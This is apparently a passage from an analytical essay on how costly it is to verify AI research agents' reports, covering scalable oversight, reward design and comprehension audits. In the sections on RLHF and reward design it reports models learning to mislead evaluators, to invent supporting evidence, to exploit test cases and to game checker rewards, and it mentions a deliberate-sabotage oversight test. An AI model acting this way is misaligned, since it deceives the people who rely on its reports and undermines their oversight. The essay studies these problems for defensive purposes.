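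Someone checking citations needs a different part of the log from someone looking for omissions. Zhang, Hwang and Nam labelled 1,177 steps that agents took in 96 web tasks. Only 25% of the steps and 42% of the visited pages mattered for verifying the final answer. The rest included abandoned searches, failed actions and scrolling. HANSEL leaves these out so that users can confirm an answer quickly, but an abandoned search may explain why a study is missing. A report could show a short list of evidence beside the text and provide the full log as a separate file.

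PaperTrail deals with a narrower kind of omission. It shows in red the relevant claims from the source papers that the AI answer left out. This would help if the agent had read the right study but ignored its most important caveat. The tool can't find papers outside the set it receives.

Even a complete log may not show how the agent used what it found. *What Happens During Autonomous Deep Research After the User Steps Away?* (2026) tried to trace material from searches into drafts and final reports. In 54 runs, it checked the first saved draft for web addresses or strings of at least 20 characters that matched the search material exactly. These matches linked a median of 2% of the draft to the searches, and no more than 12% in any run.

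In eight runs examined more closely, exact matching linked none of the 364 points tracked in the final reports to earlier material. Comparing the meaning of the passages as well linked 125, or 34%. A doctor with the same kind of log would have to guess where many sentences came from, so the agent needs to record the source of each sentence as it writes.

### Telling the checker where to start

Human analysts have faced a similar problem. In *Reasoning Transparency* (2017), a guide for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser advises authors to help readers see why they reached their conclusions. He recommends opening with a summary that links to the details, indicating which considerations matter most, and stating how confident the author is in each major claim and what supports it. Authors should say whether they read a study carefully or skimmed it, because the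 two support a claim differently.

An AI agent could follow the same advice. Its report to the doctor might state high confidence in the result of the 2011 study, which it read in full, and low confidence about use beyond three years, for which it read only two abstracts. The doctor would then know to check the second claim first. Software could use the log to fill in what the agent read, which is safer than relying on the model's recall.

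Confidence labels are useful only if they match how often the claims are correct. If the agent marks 50 claims as 95% certain, about two or three should be wrong. A developer who checks those claims and finds ten errors should recalibrate the labels or remove them. Human authors' confidence should be tested the same way, because the DeepFact specialists' high confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy.

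The report should also list the claims its conclusion depends on, so the doctor doesn't have to identify them before checking them. An agent could leave a weak claim off the list, so the doctor should still check a random sample of the other claims and whether the conclusion follows from the listed ones.

### Training models to write checkable answers

Developers can also train a model to write text that others can check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI trained one model, the prover, to solve school mathematics problems in a way that a weaker model, the verifier, would accept. The prover also practised writing convincing wrong solutions, while the verifier learned to reject them. Zhang and colleagues, in their work on interactive proofs, note that the training also made the solutions easier for people to check under time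 pressure.

But the more legible model solved fewer problems, about 60% compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. Kirchner and colleagues called this loss the "legibility tax".

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, tried to make solutions easier to check without losing accuracy by dividing the work between a solver and a translator. The solver first learns to get the right answer. The translator then rewrites the solution in a form the verifier can check, without changing the answer. The translator is also trained to write persuasive wrong solutions so that the verifier learns to reject them.

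The solver got 57.0% of the test problems right, and the translated solutions got 56.9%. Kim and Lee's version of the older method got only 22.3%, though they suggest this was partly because its prover couldn't reason before writing. The translations became shorter and more structured, but Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found them easier to check. They also used small, old models.

A developer could use one agent to do the research and another to write it up. This wouldn't correct mistakes, because a faithful writing agent keeps the research agent's wrong answers and may make them more persuasive. The training also depends on problems with known answers, which real research questions usually lack. Planted errors like those in DeepFact could provide some known answers, but a verifier trained on them might miss the errors that agents make naturally.

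Training on readers' approval carries a similar danger. SymGen's links made people more confident without helping them find more errors, and highlighting made them accept more wrong answers. If a developer rewards whatever format readers rate as most trustworthy, the agent will learn to add quotations and links that look reassuring. PaperTrail lowered people's trust, perhaps because it showed them what was unsupported or missing as well as what was supported. A better training signal would be how many planted errors readers catch with each format, and how long they take.

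### When a checkable report pays for itself

A more checkable report costs more to produce. Whether it is worth the money depends on how many people check it, how many claims they check and how much time they save:

minutes each reader must save per claim = 60 × extra production cost ÷ (readers × claims checked by each × hourly wage)

The table uses invented costs and the earlier wage of $50 an hour.

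| Extra production cost | One reader, 200 claims | Five readers, 200 claims each | One reader, 20 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5, for a second agent run | 2 seconds | Less than 1 second | 18 seconds |
| $50, for an hour of a specialist's time | 18 seconds | 4 seconds | 3 minutes |
| $400, for eight hours of a specialist's time | 2.4 minutes | 29 seconds | 24 minutes |

If the agent can add accurate quotations and links for $5, almost any saving in the doctor's time would cover the cost. Eliminating the minute the doctor spends locating each piece of evidence would save 200 minutes, worth $167.

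A graph that a specialist builds by hand is harder to justify. In the cost model, a perfect graph of the argument saves each reader 500 minutes, or 2.5 minutes per claim. At $400, the graph barely breaks even for one reader but saves five readers a net total of about $2,100. Ma argues that earlier attempts at structured publishing stalled largely because authors had to do the extra work and got little in return. AI agents could now do much of that work, which would make the $5 row more realistic than the $400 one if nobody has to spend hours correcting the graph.

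The total cost of producing and checking the report is a better measure than the cost ratio, which falls whenever production becomes more expensive. Spending an extra $5 on the doctor's $5 run would halve the ratio from 300 to 150 even if checking still cost $1,500.

The calculation also has to include errors that readers miss because of the new format. Suppose the results for highlighted answers applied to the doctor's 200 claims, 20 of them wrong. The doctor would save about 50 minutes, worth $42. There would also be about ten fewer false alarms, which would save another $144 if each would have taken a specialist 17 minutes to resolve. But the doctor would miss three or four more errors. Highlighting would therefore be worthwhile only if each missed error cost less than about $54, and a wrong claim about the safety of a medicine could easily cost more.

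## What the cost gap implies for scalable oversight

Critique agents, debate and easily checked reports are all based on the assumption that an expert can judge work with less effort than it takes to do it. Jan Leike, then leading alignment research at OpenAI, stated this assumption as "evaluation is easier than generation" in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). He wanted AI systems to do most alignment research so that people could concentrate on evaluating it. Much of that research would reach people as long written arguments, so whether his plan can work depends partly on how much effort it takes to check them.

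### Whether evaluation is easier than generation

Leike's examples range from sport, where spectators who play badly can still tell who is winning, to academic research. He estimates that a paper for NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, takes over 1,000 hours to write and that four reviewers spend about 12 hours on it in total. When the conference tested its review process, committees agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject a paper. Leike considers this a very high rate for about 1% of the effort.

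Agreement is weaker evidence than accuracy, however. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree on 62.5% of them, and committees with the same blind spot would agree on papers they had both misjudged. Leike limits his conclusion to the task of "writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS", and success at that is easier to judge than whether the paper is right. He also points out that if alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to do, a human researcher who solved the problem couldn't convince anyone else.

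In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), the alignment researcher John Wentworth rejects the premise. He is responding to the views of Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who proposed debate. Wentworth expects that if he thoroughly researched almost anything he had bought for his house, such as a chair or a refrigerator, he would find faults he hadn't noticed but would have paid to avoid. Manufacturers have little reason to fix faults that buyers don't notice. He thinks people who delegate alignment research to AI will have the same problem, because they don't know what to look for.

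A comment under the post applies this to a paper about inflammation after skull surgery. A reader can look for signs of invented data but can't tell from the paper alone whether its result is right. Another commenter replies that a buyer needs a product that is good enough, not perfect. This also applies to the doctor, who can act on a report with several small mistakes if none of them affects the conclusion.

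Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), argues that whether checking takes less work than producing depends on the task. A completed Sudoku is easier to check than to solve, while checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. He adds that fact-checking every statement in an essay might take longer than writing it.

People disagree partly because they compare checking time with different things. An expert needs about 85 hours to check the doctor's invented report thoroughly, which is about 250 times as long as the agent's run. A team typically spends 10 to 14 months on a medical review done by hand. Such a review is more rigorous than an agent's report, but checking the report is still likely to take less time than doing the research without AI. Delegating the report is therefore likely to save work, but unchecked reports can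 accumulate quickly because agents produce them much faster than experts can check them.

For Leike's argument to hold for long reports, checking a report must take less time than producing it, and an expert, with AI help if necessary, must be able to find the errors that matter. In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he argues that it is much easier to judge whether a bug pointed out by a model is real than to find the bug. The DeepFact results support him, since specialists judged far more claims correctly once they could review AI checkers' evidence.

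Wentworth's argument holds only if important faults stay hidden even from buyers who look for them and get help. The specialists' confidence in their unaided verdicts fits his view, and so does the case of a missing study that the doctor has no reason to suspect exists. Leike's premise therefore holds fairly well for errors that an expert can find by comparing a sentence with a source. It is much weaker for omissions and for the choice of how to combine studies, because the AI critic may have searched the same databases as the report's writer or accepted the writer's method.

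Leike describes two situations in which evaluating work may not be easier than producing it. The first is when the work is designed to mislead, which may make it much harder to evaluate than honest work. The second is when the evaluator can't get feedback from the real world. If a program might contain malicious code, for example, nobody can safely run it to see what it does, and rewriting it could be easier than finding a hidden flaw. A doctor who reads a synthesis has a similar problem, because usually no quick test can show whether its conclusion is true.

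### What a training reward encourages

Developers use evaluations to train models as well as to judge finished work. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the developer trains the first model to give answers with high predicted ratings. If the raters miss certain errors, this training doesn't teach the model to avoid them.

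*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect on people. The researchers trained a small model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers. Evaluators then had three minutes to judge each answer, with the passage in front of them. The researchers tried two training rewards, one based on human judgments of similar arguments and the other on users' general preferences between chatbots.

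| Training reward | Wrong answers approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| General preferences between chatbots | 46.7% | 70.2% |

Training made the answers more persuasive but barely more correct. The evaluators' feedback suggested that the model, which nobody had instructed to mislead, had learned to select or invent supporting evidence and to give consistent arguments for false answers.

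Wen and colleagues found a similar effect in programming. Their evaluators typically tested a program with two or three simple inputs, so the researchers rewarded a model for passing the two simplest tests. After training, the model wrote more programs that passed the evaluators' own tests but were wrong. The evaluators' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%, although they had ten minutes per program and could run the code.

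The models in this study are now very old, and three minutes is too short to read a long passage carefully, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often current models mislead people. It does show that ordinary training can produce the effect, and people who receive many reports normally have limited time to check them.

A developer could train a research agent with an automated checker instead of human raters. The table gives an idea of what each checker tested on DeepFact-Bench would encourage. It assumes a hypothetical reward of one point for each claim the checker accepts and minus one for each claim it flags. The figures are averages per claim, calculated from the acceptance and detection rates given earlier.

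| Checker used as the reward | Points for a supported claim | Points for an unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | −0.26 | −0.54 |
| GPT-Researcher | +0.98 | +0.56 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims together | +0.78 | −0.12 |
| DeepFact-Eval, one claim at a time | +0.76 | −0.54 |

The cost of checking reports affects what a developer can afford to teach an agent. If GPT-Researcher scored the reports during training, an agent would gain by padding them with unsupported claims. With VeriScore, it would lose points even for most true claims, so it might learn to write very little, or only simple facts that appear in search snippets. DeepFact-Eval rewards supported claims and penalises the others, but checking claims one at a time costs $232 per report, or $2.3 million for 10,000 training reports. Checking claims in groups would reduce the total to $420,000 but would penalise unsupported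 claims only weakly.

A developer could make up for a low detection rate with a larger penalty. GPT-Researcher catches 22% of unsupported claims, so a penalty of about 3.6 points per flag would make such claims lose points on average. A larger penalty doesn't deter errors that the checker never flags, so an agent that left out the large fifth study might lose nothing. A rubric, which is a list of criteria that a model scores, can miss the same kind of error, as the earlier checklist for the doctor's question did.

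The rates in the table also come from reports by agents that hadn't trained against these checkers. Suppose a checker catches 15 of the 20 errors in the doctor's report, and training teaches the agent to avoid all 15. The new report is much better, but the checker gives it a perfect score despite its five remaining errors. If the agent instead learns to replace errors the checker catches with errors it misses, the score improves even though the report is no better. To tell these cases apart, the developer needs an expert to check a sample of reports against evidence that wasn't used to compute the reward.

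More recent training has also produced models that exploit their rewards. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike is still optimistic about alignment, but he notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet often exploited test cases and that OpenAI's o1 showed high rates of deception in evaluations. He counts both among the early models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning. Automatic tests didn't prevent the problem, and someone reading a report usually has less to go on than test results.

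### Research with and without an outcome measure

Wei expects AI to improve fastest at tasks that are easy to verify, and calls this "verifier's law". He lists five properties that make a task suitable for training. One of his examples is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of a fixed size. Google's AlphaEvolve worked on this problem by proposing many solutions and scoring each one. The table compares it with a synthesis of medical studies.

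| Property | Packing hexagons | Synthesis of medical studies |
|---|---|---|
| People agree on what counts as a good answer | A smaller outer hexagon is better | Experts may disagree about how to combine the studies |
| Checking takes seconds | A program measures the result | An unaided specialist takes about 17 minutes per claim |
| One can check many answers at once | Yes | Only with automated checkers |
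| The score closely tracks quality | Yes | Unaided specialists judged 60.8% of hidden test claims correctly |
| The score ranks many answers | By size | By share of supported claims, which ignores omissions |

*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, similarly argues that a discovery is trustworthy when something other than the model's judgment determines which results are accepted. For example, Lean can reject an invalid proof, and AlphaTensor, a system that looks for faster ways to multiply matrices, keeps only algebraically valid results.

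An outcome measure can still be wrong or incomplete. Ding and colleagues describe A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that made dozens of inorganic compounds. Other scientists later questioned whether it had identified the compounds correctly. In the study by Wen and colleagues, the programs passed the tests used as their reward, but those tests covered too few cases to show that a program worked.

Outcomes sometimes eventually show whether a synthesis was right. A large new trial could show whether the doctor's report was right about long-term heart risk, but only several years after the doctor had to decide. Wei similarly notes that anyone can invent a diet in a sentence, but testing it takes years. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* suggests that some parts of alignment research also seem easier to evaluate than others. Alignment researchers could therefore get reliable AI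 help with experiments well before they can trust an AI system's synthesis of the results.

Wei notes that preparation can make a task easier to check, as an answer key does for a mathematics competition. Hidden test claims serve as an answer key for scoring checkers, and a completed systematic review can serve as one for scoring an agent. Both take expert time to prepare, but a developer can reuse them to compare many systems. They are less useful to the doctor, whose question may have no completed review. An agent could also predict the results of trials before they are published, which would test its synthesis against evidence it couldn't have read. A single trial would be a noisy test, so a developer would need many predictions to score an agent fairly.

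### An oversight budget

A team with a fixed number of expert-hours faces the same limit that Ma describes for whole fields:

share of claims checked = expert-hours × 60 ÷ (reports × claims per report × minutes per claim)

up to a maximum of 100%. Suppose a hospital has 170 expert-hours a week for checking, a little more than four full-time specialists. At 17 minutes per claim, they can check 600 claims, or three reports of 200 claims each. The table shows what happens as the hospital receives more reports. It assumes that 10% of claims are wrong and that the specialists catch 60% of the errors in the claims they check.

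| Reports per week | Share checked at 17 minutes per claim | Errors left | Share checked at 8.5 minutes per claim | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 24 | 100% | 24 |
| 6 | 50% | 84 | 100% | 48 |
| 12 | 25% | 204 | 50% | 168 |
| 30 | 10% | 564 | 20% | 528 |
| 120 | 2.5% | 2,364 | 5% | 2,328 |

The specialists catch about 36 errors a week at 17 minutes per claim, however many reports arrive. Halving the time per claim raises this to about 72 when there are at least six reports. That doubles the share of claims they can check, but if the number of reports doubled every six months, the share would fall back to its earlier level after six months.

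Faster checking also helps only if the specialists remain almost as accurate. If halving the time reduced their detection rate from 60% to 30%, they would still catch 36 errors a week. In the test of highlighted answers described earlier, students similarly worked faster but caught almost the same number of errors per minute. A hospital that recorded only the number of claims checked would count a result like the students' as an improvement of about a third.

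A critique agent would change the budget more. If specialists spent about five and a half hours per report judging the agent's objections, the team could cover about 31 reports a week and still correct around 12 of the 20 errors in each. The agent would cost about $7,200 a week, compared with $8,500 for the specialists' time at the invented wage of $50 an hour. The gain may be smaller for specialists who are new to the claims.

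The team can also choose what to leave unchecked. Checking only the 15 backbone claims in each report would use the whole budget at 40 reports a week. Alternatively, the team could spread its 600 checks at random. With 120 reports, each would get five checks, which would have only a 27% chance of catching any of a report's 20 errors. But 600 accurate checks would estimate the overall error rate to within about 1.2 percentage points, or somewhat more if errors cluster in particular reports. The hospital would then know how much to trust the agent in general, but not which reports were wrong.

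### Review that continues on paper

An institution with too little time can check fewer claims or check the same number less carefully, and the second is harder to notice. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, looked for signs of less careful checking in open-source AI projects, whose code review records are public. Between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the amount of code submitted by regular contributors rose by a median of 183%.

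Somebody other than the author still formally reviewed about 80% of changes with no detected use of AI, the same share as before. But by June 2026, the number of reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to 46% of its earlier level for these changes, and to 36% of that level for changes made with AI. Fewer comments could mean that the code had improved or that people discussed it elsewhere, so Bodkin and colleagues treat the decline only as suggestive evidence that reviewers were paying less attention. An institution that counted completed reviews would have seen almost no change for the code without detected AI use.

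Peer review has a related problem. Ma cites a report in *Nature* that AI had generated 21% of the reviews for a major AI conference. An editor who assumed people had written those reviews would overestimate how much independent checking the papers had received.

Errors can spread further if institutions store reports that nobody has checked. If the hospital adds the doctor's report to a library that other agents search, a later report can cite its mistaken conclusion. That citation would pass a check of whether the source supports the claim. Ma warns that unreliable documents can enter citation records and AI training data in this way.

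Feng and Liu describe a workflow in which agents do much of the literature review, coding and writing, while the researcher remains responsible for quality control. That division is reasonable for a few projects, but readers can't tell from the responsible person's name on a report how much of it that person checked.

Human review is therefore a stage of research whose reliability somebody has to measure. Ding and colleagues rank the signals that can verify a result in eight tiers, with formal proof checkers at the top, followed by executable tests and physical measurements. Human judgment is in the lowest band, along with weak signals and the opinions of models. Of the 24 working systems they examined, 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run. A reviewer with the code but no logs may be unable to tell whether the reported result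 came from a typical run or the best of many.

Ding and colleagues also checked the reliability of their coding by having a second person repeat some of it. The two coders agreed less often about a system's autonomy, its checks for novelty and its selection of results than about what it had released. Ding and colleagues therefore treat the less reliable figures as a guide to direction only. A hospital could measure its reviewers by mixing hidden test claims into their work, as in the DeepFact study, and tracking what share the reviewers catch as the number of reports grows.

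### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues propose a different check, the comprehension audit, for companies whose AI systems do much of their AI research. The audit tests whether the people responsible for a piece of work understand it. The work might be a completed experiment, a new dataset or a change to how the company trains its models, and it may combine the output of hundreds of agent runs.

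Independent auditors study the work, then question the people responsible for about 90 minutes, as in a thesis defence. The staff get short notice so they can't catch up beforehand, and they can't use AI to produce their answers. At least one of them must be able to explain each important part of the design, the code and the process, and show familiarity with the findings and how the team analysed them. They don't have to explain a neural network's behaviour beyond what the field already understands.

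If the team fails, the company has to pause any release that depends on the work until the team fixes the gap. After repeated failures, the unit would lose permission to release anything. OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, which would make such audits possible, but neither company has committed to testing what its staff understand.

The number of audits needed can be calculated in the same way as the number of claims to sample. If 25% of projects would fail, 17 random audits a quarter have a 99% chance of including at least one of them. If only 5% would fail, the company needs 90 audits for the same chance. These figures apply only if auditors recognise every serious gap. If they recognised 60% of them, 17 audits would have a 94% chance of exposing at least one failure when 25% of projects would fail. Bodkin and colleagues want auditors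 to use warning signs as well, such as a fall in review comments, because random selection alone would be slow to reveal a problem that affects few projects.

Bodkin and colleagues propose a pilot of 22 audits over three months, which they expect to take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time. They acknowledge that finding no gaps could mean either that the staff understood their work or that the audits missed problems. Including cases with known answers would help here too. The paper describes a related proposal in which a company would instruct an AI system to sabotage some of its research and see whether the company's oversight caught it.

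The pilot works out to about 52 hours per audit, close to the 56 hours an unassisted specialist would need to check every claim in the doctor's report. An audit that long makes sense for a large project that affects many later ones, but for a single report the hospital could spend the same time checking the claims. The doctor could also pass a comprehension audit by clearly explaining a report that missed the fifth study, because Bodkin and colleagues don't count errors of scientific judgment as failures of comprehension.
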